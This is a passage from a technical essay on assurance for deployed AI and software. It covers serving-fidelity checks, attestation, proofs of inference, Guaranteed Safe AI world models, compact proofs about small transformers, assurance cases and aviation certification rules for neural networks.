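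The remedy is to split each sum in the same way whatever the batch size. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs before this change and the same output after it. Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%, because the engine can no longer choose the fastest split for each batch. Outputs can still change when an operator divides the network among a different number of GPUs, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*.

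If a service's answers are repeatable, an auditor who has the weights and the same hardware and software can check the service by rerunning a request, which should produce exactly the same tokens. Without repeatability, the auditor has to tolerate small differences and might miss a lightly quantised copy.

### Is this the network that the evaluators tested?

The simplest evidence is a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone with a file can compute and that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If an evaluator publishes the hash of the weights they tested, an operator can confirm that the server has loaded the same file. Hashing Beam's 16-bit weights takes about 17 minutes at 1 GB per second and does not slow down answers. But quantisation changes the hash, so the evaluator must test and hash the converted file. A match also does not verify the compiler, the cache format or the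 system prompt. None of Anthropic's three serving faults would have changed a hash of the weights. Later bit flips in GPU memory would also go undetected unless the operator recomputed the hash from that memory. Users of a remote service cannot compute the hash themselves, so they have to trust the operator's report.

Hardware attestation reduces the need for that trust. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The user's program checks the signature and compares the hash with a published one. If the measured software in turn checks the hash of the weights and settings, the user also has evidence of which weights and settings the server is using. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues reported in 2024 that running language models in the protected mode of NVIDIA's H100 GPU slowed most typical queries by less than 7%.

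Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is correct. The servers affected by Anthropic's compiler fault would have passed, because they were running the code Anthropic intended to deploy. The signature is also trustworthy only if the chip's key stays secret. In 2025 researchers extracted such keys from server processors by attaching a cheap device to the memory. The owner of a machine could use an extracted key to forge the evidence.

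Outsiders can test a service through its programming interface (API) without the operator's help. They send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the network, collect several answers to each, and measure whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source. They then shuffle the answers between the two groups to see how large a difference could arise by chance. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used such a test in 2024 and found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models gave answers that were distributed differently from those produced by Meta's published weights.

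Testers can compare a deployed model's outputs with those of a trusted copy for only the price of the queries, but outsiders have no such copy of Claude or other closed models. A detected difference may be harmless, and the test can easily miss a rare fault. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, 100 test requests have a 45% chance of never reaching it. Anthropic's misrouted requests tended to cluster, which makes a test from one account even less informative. A dishonest operator could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

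A cryptographic proof of inference is the strictest option. The operator publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the server sends a proof that the answer came from the committed weights and the given input, and the user can check it without trusting the operator or the chip. Producing the proof is slow. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a network with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was under 200 kilobytes.

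These proof systems work with whole numbers, so the proof describes a fixed-point version of the network. If the operator serves a floating-point version, the proof is about a different copy from the one users reach. The proof covers the system prompt, the sampling and the filters only if the operator includes them in the statement. It also links the answer only to the committed weights, so the published results apply only if the evaluator tested those same weights in the same fixed-point form.

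## What can be specified and proved about large models

Even if an operator can show that a server runs exactly the weights that evaluators tested, a proof about those weights needs a formal statement to prove. For compiled software, that statement is the specification. People most want a large language model to be harmless and honest, but neither property has an accepted formal statement.

### Weights compared with software

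In one respect, weights are easier to reason about than a C program. A file of weights, together with a description of the network's layers, defines one exact function on the real numbers, with nothing like C's undefined behaviour. If an engineer also fixes the precision and order of every operation, the result defines exactly what a deployed copy computes. A proof could in principle show that the code on a graphics processor computes the real-number function to within a stated error, much as CompCert's proof shows that assembly code follows its source. The analogy with software fails higher up:

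| Link | Compiled program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What people want → specification | People write a specification, which may contain errors | No accepted specification of "harmless" or "honest" |
| Specification → source code | Programmers choose a design and can explain its parts | Training adjusts the weights until the answers score well, and nobody writes a design |
| Source code → binary | A proof can compare the compiler's output with the source | A proof could compare the serving code with the weights |
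| Binary → hardware | The chip must match its model | The same |

A theorem like CompCert's, which proves that a compiler preserves the behaviour of source code, would have no source behaviour to preserve if training were treated as compiling examples into weights. A language's semantics defines what source code does, but training examples do not settle what the network should do with any other input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also note, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, that similar training runs with similar performance can produce significantly different weights.

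People can prove things about the output of an untrusted process if they have a description to compare it with and know why the output works. Having both matters more than whether a person wrote the model's weights. Sewell and colleagues did not trust the GCC compiler, but they could compare the binary it produced with seL4's C code. The proof of binary search relies on low ≤ mid ≤ high, an invariant the programmer had in mind from the start. With a trained network, researchers have to discover such invariants afterwards.

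It is hard to specify how a large model should behave. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts outside the conversation, since a dose of medicine that is safe for an adult may kill a child. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" is harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. A measurable proxy for harm may agree with people's judgement in ordinary cases but stop agreeing once a system optimises for it.

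### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

A specification that mentions only the text going in and coming out cannot mention harm to a patient. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want to add a formal description of the surroundings, which they call a world model. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, would produce statements of the form

P(the system violates its specification, according to the world model) ≤ p.

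The world model has to predict what each output would lead to, in enough detail to express the specification. Where its builders are unsure, it should allow too many outcomes rather than too few, so that

beh(world) ⊆ beh(world model).

The same inclusion lets a clean model-checking result carry over to code. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. The levels in between include trained simulators that nobody can inspect and, higher up, models that experts have fully audited.

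The safety specification has to define which effects are acceptable and how much risk society will tolerate. It can be as narrow as a rule that a robot never hits anything, or broad enough to cover everything people might want.

The verifier has to supply either a proof or an upper bound, p, on the true probability under the world model. Ordinary tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke failures, do not qualify because they give no such bound.

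Dalrymple and colleagues also show how an imperfect world model weakens the guarantee. If a system provably meets its specification for n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose ε is one in a million and the system acts once a second. After a million steps, or about twelve days, the guaranteed probability has fallen to 37%. The true probability may be much higher, but a useful guarantee over a year would need a far smaller ε. Nobody can prove a value for ε, because it describes how well the world model fits the world, so people have to estimate it from observations.

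*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn such models and refine them as they act, and cites methods for measuring the error of a learned abstraction. Such a measurement is reliable only within the range of conditions tested.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, calls the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive. Much of the dispute is about biology. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a system that screens DNA orders and provably keeps the risk of harmful uses below a set bound. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that the idea calls for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A leading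 2022 simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Even with better physics, a simulation would need measurements to start from, and these can be very large. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone cannot establish whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

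The first of their three main replies is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. That is true, and explicit assumptions help reviewers, but writing an assumption down does not make it more accurate.

They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. But a planner needs predictions only for the path it chooses, whereas a verifier needs a bound that covers every path. The planner's knowledge may also be stored in weights that nobody can audit.

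For human behaviour, proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI suggest allowing a set of possible reactions and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Microsoft faces the same difficulty with the stubs that stand in for Windows when it checks a driver. If the world model allows every possible reaction to an answer, it includes readers who do harm, and no useful chatbot can meet the specification. If it excludes some reactions, someone has to justify excluding them.

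Narrowing the claim removes part of the disagreement. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof is about the software that compares sequences and requires no simulation of the body. However, it gives no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

Critics also argue that a proof about a synthesiser describes a design, so a buyer still has to establish that the machine on the bench matches it. Hardware attestation helps with checking the software, but not with detecting hidden changes to the circuits.

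The objection about the scale of proofs has weakened since 2024, when formal proof was so laborious that few large software projects had attempted it. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to take over much of the work, and that has begun to happen. The critics' more lasting objection is that world models and specifications would remain difficult to produce even if proofs took no effort.

### What ARIA changed

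The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, set up the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to test this approach. ARIA hoped that demonstrating AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical work would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

ARIA stopped a funding round for machine-learning research shortly before applications closed. Its staff expected many of the capabilities they had planned to fund to arrive soon anyway, and thought it more likely than not that they would choose no team (ARIA, November 2025). In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million had moved from that research to tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof. Ammann also judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more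 resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets include code on Android devices and systems that contain AI agents. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann's document sets out aims and spending and reports no working gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI system. The change of direction gives the critics some support, because the first applications are in software, where specifications are easiest to write, rather than in biology or human behaviour.

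### Proofs about small transformers

Gross and colleagues avoided the specification problem by choosing a task with an obvious right answer. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer and 8,320 weights. The goal was to prove a lower bound on accuracy when all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists are equally likely.

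Running the network on every list gives a perfect bound, but each number added to the list multiplies the computation required by at least 64. Gross and colleagues looked for a shorter proof using mechanistic interpretability, research into how a network's parameters carry out its task. They found that these networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copy the number with the most weight.

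Because the network takes a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers can mislead it no more than the worst of those numbers would alone. Take the list (5, 17, 40, 8). Roughly speaking, the network must get it right if it gets right every simpler list made from 40, the final 8 and one other number, such as (5, 5, 40, 8) and (17, 17, 40, 8). That leaves fewer than 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers, however long the original list is. The proof counts a list as correct only if all its simpler versions pass. These are the average results:

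| Numbers in list | Method | Proved accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Run every list | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| 4 | Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| 4 | Avoid checking every such combination | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| 4 | Also use the cheapest bounds for two parts of the network | 28.3% | 2²¹ |
| 20 | Run every list | Infeasible | 2¹⁴⁸ |
| 20 | Check combinations of three numbers | 88.4% | 2²⁹ |

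For lists of four numbers, checking combinations takes about four million times less arithmetic than running every list, and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five points. The shorter proofs lower it much more, although the networks themselves are just as accurate. These proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and assume the worst case for the remaining error. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became useless. Quantisation has a similar gap between worst-case and typical errors.

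Later work has covered other small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of such networks, and neither led to a useful bound. Wu and colleagues' explanation gave a proof that was three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aims for bounds for a network component that adds numbers as on a clock face, with computing time that grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

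The largest attempt is *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which includes Gross among its contributors and studies TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in every layer through one shared set of features. A general recipe turns the crosscoder into a proof, so nobody has to write a new proof for each language model. If εₗ bounds the error of this description at layer l, then

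εₗ ≤ Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ + δₗ,

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and δₗ is the new error it adds. Suppose every K is 3 and every δ is 0.01. The bound is 0.4 after four layers and 295 after ten. For TinyStories, the recipe gives a meaningful bound within single layers of one type, but none for the whole language model.

Under these theorems, a network with 95% proved accuracy may still fail on exactly the lists that an attacker picks, although the calculation can also show which groups of lists the guarantee covers. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Gross and colleagues explain that a deployed copy would need two further bounds, one for rounding in the network and one for rounding in the calculation of the guarantee, and they leave both to future work. Robustness proofs have been applied to much larger networks, but each covers only small changes to one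 input.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark described a way to avoid reasoning about a network's weights. An automated tool studied a small network that had learned to add, and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. Tegmark's team then used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. The proof covers only the extracted program, so anyone who deploys the network instead of the program must still show that the two agree.

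### Proving the software around the network

Engineers can often get a useful guarantee without proving anything about the weights. Suppose a network proposes doses for a medical pump. A checker records the total dose d delivered in the past hour, and passes on a proposed dose a only if

a ≥ 0 and d + a ≤ L,

where L is the hourly limit. The pump then never exceeds L in any hour, whatever the network proposes. The proof treats the network as an arbitrary function, so quantisation, batching and bugs in the inference engine cannot invalidate it. Quark's developers protected their browser in the same way.

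This argument depends on the chain for the checker instead of the chain for the network. Someone still has to choose L correctly for the patient, ensure that commands cannot reach the pump without passing through the checker, and trust the clock and the hardware. A checker that refuses every dose also meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that some systems cannot just stop when a check fails. A self-driving car, for instance, needs a trustworthy backup controller that can bring it to a safe state.

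The car also shows where a checker stops helping. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration b, a car needs a distance of

v·t + v²/(2b)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 50 metres. A proved checker can forbid this speed whenever the car ahead is closer than 50 metres. But if a neural network estimates the gap as 60 metres when it is really 40, the checker allows a speed at which the car cannot stop in time. The theorem is about the reported distance, so the network is back in the trusted base.

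For AI agents, a proved interface can restrict which files an agent reads, which programs it runs and where it sends messages. There is some evidence that such barriers resist attack. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. But an agent can still influence what people do through the messages the interface allows. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the use of AI to write verified software but denied that it could replace work on AI safety. That view fits the method's limits, because the hardest properties to specify concern the content of what a network writes.

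### When AI systems write the proofs

Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof is enormous, but a reader can check in minutes that the formal statement expresses the theorem correctly, and no deployed artefact has to match that statement. Software rarely has such a short specification, as Pierce found with seL4's main theorem.

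Making proofs easier to produce helps most where a precise statement already exists and only needs the work of proving it. This is true of much of the middle of the software chain, including the steps from design to source code and from source code to binary. Developers could extend proofs to the parsers and network code where Fonseca's team and kirancodes found bugs, and could prove statements they had assumed ("admitted") to save time. They could also redo a proof after every change, or produce one for every seL4 configuration that lacks it.

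AI may also help prove that controllers for physical systems are safe. One way to prove this is to find a function B that is at most 0 in every starting state, is above 0 in every unsafe state, and never goes from at most 0 to above 0 in one step. By induction, the system then never reaches an unsafe state. Finding B can be very hard, but checking a proposed B is often much easier, so AI can do the search without anyone having to trust it. The proof still depends on equations for how the physical system moves.

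More proof cannot show that a specification matches what people want, that a chip follows its model or that a world model fits the world. Ammann writes that as proofs spread, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". AI can help people review these by looking for counterexamples, or for cases where two candidate specifications conflict. But AI systems also write specifications and design documents faster than people can read them, which is how the flaw in the xv6 crash theorem went unnoticed for a time.

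Making proofs easier to produce would not supply the specification that large language models lack. It may not yield compact proofs of performance either. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors inside a network do not build up. If so, a better prover could search faster but would still find no short proof in those cases.

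## How an assurance case accounts for what the proof leaves out

A proof can show that a medical pump's checker never lets the hourly dose exceed the limit L, but a hospital wants to know whether the pump is safe for its patients. An assurance case connects the proof to the hospital's question. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

The top claim names the system, its use and its surroundings, for example that this pump will not deliver a dangerous dose of this drug on an adult ward. The argument divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. A formal proof is one piece of such evidence, and the claims that it leaves open need evidence of their own:

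| Claim | Possible evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The checker's source code enforces L | A proof that a proof checker reruns after every change | 1% |
| The binary does what the source code does | A verified compiler, or translation validation | 1% |
| No command reaches the pump without passing through the checker | A design review and attempts to get round the checker | 2% |
| The clock and processor behave as the proof assumes | Hardware tests, and self-checks during use | 1% |
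| L is safe for these patients | Clinical data and review by pharmacists | 5% |

The percentages are invented for illustration. Most of the claims come from the theorem's hypotheses, so a published list of assumptions like seL4's is a good starting point for an assurance case. If an assumption is known to be false, as seL4's assumption about timing is, the case must narrow its top claim or describe another defence.

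Dross, Foliard and colleagues, in *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*, describe how engineers at Altran UK use SPARK, a subset of the language Ada designed for proof. The engineers decide which code to write in SPARK, what to prove about it, and how other work will satisfy or compensate for the proof's assumptions. In a system called SHOLIS, they proved that the most critical parts met a full specification, but proved only that less critical parts were free of run-time errors. The argument then depended on the less critical code not interfering with the rest. They supported that claim by checking which shared data each part could access. Some of the paper's contributors work for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools.

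An assurance case can be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Reviewers should therefore look for ways each claim could be false, rather than just confirm that it has a document attached.

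### Adding up the doubts

The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For the pump, the chance that at least one claim is false is therefore at most

1% + 1% + 2% + 1% + 5% = 10%.

This holds whether or not the doubts are related. If they are independent, the chance that at least one claim is false is 1 − 0.99³ × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 9.7%. If the claims tend to be false together, perhaps because one careless team did all the work, the chance could be as low as 5%, which is the largest doubt about any single claim.

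The sum also shows where more work would help. Removing all doubt about the proof would lower the bound from 10% to 9%, while halving the doubt about L would lower it to 7.5%.

The 10% is a bound on the chance that the argument contains a false claim, not the chance that a patient comes to harm. A limit that is slightly too high, for example, might never hurt anyone. But the sum covers only the listed claims. The proofs about WPA2 would have looked strong by this method because nobody had listed a claim about installing the same key twice.

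### A second channel that may be perfect

Safety assessors often need to know the probability that a system will fail on demand, meaning when it has to act. In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby published a way to estimate this probability from confidence in a proof. Their method applies to systems with two channels, where an accident happens only if both fail.

Multiplying the failure rates of two channels is valid only if their failures are independent. In that case, two channels that each fail on one demand in 1,000 would both fail on one in a million. Failures are often not independent, because a demand that is difficult for one program tends to be difficult for another. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of 27 programs that different people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independence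 would predict.

Littlewood and Rushby use a different number for the second channel: the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Let p be the chance that channel A fails on a random demand, and q the chance that channel B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. If B is imperfect, it may still work on the demand in question. So

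P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p × q.

The last step is valid because B's perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. Once p is fixed, learning that B has a flaw somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on the next demand.

For the pump, channel A is the neural network that proposes doses and channel B is the checker. Suppose, again for illustration, that the network proposes an overdose once in 1,000 doses and that there is a 1% chance that the checker has a flaw. The chance that the pump delivers an overdose on a given occasion is then at most

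10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

Rushby, whom Dross and colleagues quote, calls the probability of imperfection a bridge between the correctness that formal verification aims for and the reliability that assessments of whole systems require.

The result applies only if channel B is simple enough that perfection is plausible, which rules out another large neural network. The rate p must also be measured under the conditions of actual use, so a rate measured on adults would not apply to children. Perfection here means freedom from design faults, so the probability of a chip breaking needs a separate estimate.

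Nobody knows p and q exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose the developers were equally likely to have been careful, with p = 0.0002 and q = 0.002, or careless, with p = 0.0018 and q = 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of p × q is 1.64 × 10⁻⁵, 64% above the product of the averages.

A mistake that affects both channels is worse. If the developers used the same wrong value of L to test the network and to write the checker, both could approve the same overdose. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside a probability c for shared faults of this kind and assuming that both channels then always fail. The bound becomes

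c + (1 − c) × p × q.

Even if c is only one in 10,000, the bound rises from 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. When the two channels share a specification, doubt about it can easily outweigh everything the second channel contributes.

The method's weakest point is q. Testers can estimate p, since about 3,000 random demands without a failure give 95% confidence that p is below one in 1,000. But no test of a single program measures the chance that the program is perfect, so in practice q is an expert's opinion. Supporting a q of 1% by counting would require about 300 comparable verified programs, all without a flaw, and someone would still have to judge which programs are comparable.

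Perfection is also a demanding standard, because a single flaw makes a channel imperfect, even if that flaw would almost never matter. In 2017 Xingyu Zhao and colleagues extended the method to "quasi-perfect" channels, whose failure rate is so low that a whole fleet would probably never have a failure.

### When a proof replaces tests in aviation

Aviation authorities ask for evidence that the developers of flight software have met the objectives in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, rather than for the probability that the software is perfect. The number of objectives depends on the harm that a fault could cause, from level A (catastrophic) through C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). DO-178C does not fully explain why meeting the objectives should make software safe. Michael Holloway of NASA has reconstructed the missing argument as an assurance case.

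DO-333, a supplement published in 2011, lets developers use formal analysis instead of some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, and developers must state and justify their assumptions, including those about the target computer and the range of the data. Under this rule, Bentley would have had to justify treating integers as unbounded in his proof of binary search.

DO-178C's tests run the compiled program, which the standard calls object code, so they can catch some of the compiler's mistakes as well as the programmer's. A developer who replaces them with a proof about source code must therefore show that the proved properties also hold for the object code. Evidence for this could come from a verified compiler such as CompCert, from translation validation, or from a study of how the compiler translates each construct in the program. Developers must still run some tests on the target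 computer to show that the software and hardware work together.

Testers normally measure which parts of the code their tests reach, partly to find code that isn't needed to meet any requirement. This measurement is lost when a proof replaces the tests, so under DO-333, developers instead provide evidence that the requirements are complete and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unused parts.

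The tools may need qualification, which means evidence that they work for their intended purpose. How much evidence is needed depends on what a faulty tool could do. Requirements are strictest for a code generator whose output nobody checks, because it can put an error into the aircraft, and lighter for a proof tool, which can only miss an error.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI tools. A tool might not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified, but it does if a safety activity relies on unverified output. By this reasoning, an AI system that writes proofs could be used without qualification as long as a trustworthy proof checker checks every proof.

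### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of software and hardware, have seven assurance levels. Beckert, Bruns and Grebing examined version 3.1 in *Mind the Gap*. The two highest levels required formal models, and the seventh also required a proof that a formal high-level design matches the functional specification. No level required a proof that the code follows the design. Developers had to test the product, but did not have to relate the tests formally to the design or the security model.

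For example, the Mondex electronic purse, a payment card, was certified at the highest level of an older European scheme based on handwritten proofs that did not cover the code. Peter Schmitt and Isabel Tonin later wrote a new version in Java Card and proved its code correct, but their proof does not apply to the certified cards.

Beckert and colleagues counted more than a thousand products certified under the Common Criteria in March 2010, of which only three, all hardware, had reached level 6 or 7. They noted that the levels measure how thoroughly evaluators have examined a product, not how secure it is. A new edition of the standard came out in 2022, and findings about version 3.1 do not automatically apply to it. Whichever edition a certificate cites, a buyer should ask whether anyone compared the code with the formal design.

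### What regulators ask of trained networks

DO-178C works badly for neural networks because developers can't trace a single weight to a requirement, as they can a line of code. Measuring how much of the program the tests reach doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

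EASA set out what it expects instead in the second issue of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. The paper treats the trained network and the implemented network, the version that runs on the aircraft, as separate objects. Its objectives for implementation include the following:

| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| IMP-01 | Set tolerances for differences between the outputs of the two networks |
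| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimisation, and check its effect |
| IMP-06 | Verify that none of these steps has harmed the properties that the trained network should keep |
| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training computer and the one used for verification |
| IMP-08 to IMP-10 | Check performance, stability and robustness on the implemented network |
| IMP-11 | Test the network on its target platform, and then with the sensors and other parts around it |

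IMP-06 comes closest to asking for a proof that spans the gap. EASA expects that developers will need special verification methods to meet it, and gives formal methods as an example. The tolerances from IMP-01 show how such an argument could work. Suppose a proof establishes that, for all small changes to an image, the trained network scores the correct class at least m above every other class. Suppose also that no score in the implemented network differs from the trained network's by more than δ. In the worst case the correct score falls by δ and a rival's rises by δ, so the implemented network's margin is at least

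m − 2δ.

If m is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the margin is at least 0.1 and the robustness result also holds for the deployed network. But the bound δ must hold for every input the proof covers. EASA also mentions running both networks on the same test data and obtaining the same results. This is much easier, but it bounds the difference only on the inputs tested.

The same distinction applies to optimisation. Developers may switch to fixed-point arithmetic (one form of quantisation) or use the Winograd method if the network's behaviour stays within the tolerances. Otherwise, they must return to the learning stage and verify the changed network there. If they move an approved network to a new processor, EASA expects them to revisit all the implementation objectives in the table, but not to repeat the training work.

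EASA recognised that formal methods for robustness seemed limited to the area around individual inputs. Existing guidance also did not cover graphics processors, whose parts can interfere with one another in complicated ways, so EASA said they would need their own guidance.

The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present.

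SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing industry's counterpart, a standard called ARP6983/ED-324. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported that the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards, and only up to level C.

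Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment manufacturers, explain that under the draft, developers still build each item (a single piece of software or hardware) to the existing standards. But checks on separate items cannot show that the implemented network is faithful to the trained one, so developers have to assess that after integrating the network into the surrounding software or system.

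The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process too much and the deployed artefact too little. It expects developers to set requirements for properties such as accuracy, expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. This is reasonable, because a careful training process cannot reveal a fault that a conversion tool introduces later. But if the test data came from the same unrepresentative source as the training data, the deployed network can pass its tests and still fail in service, so regulators also need evidence about the data.

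The FAA has tried its approach on a small network from Collins Aerospace, where one of the three writers works. The network, a level D function, recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who make the decision. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance, and the usual requirements still applied in full even though the network was only one component of a larger program. There is no agreed way yet to show compliance for more critical functions. EASA will not initially accept learned components at levels A or B, and the committee writing ARP6983/ED-324 has not agreed on guidance for them.
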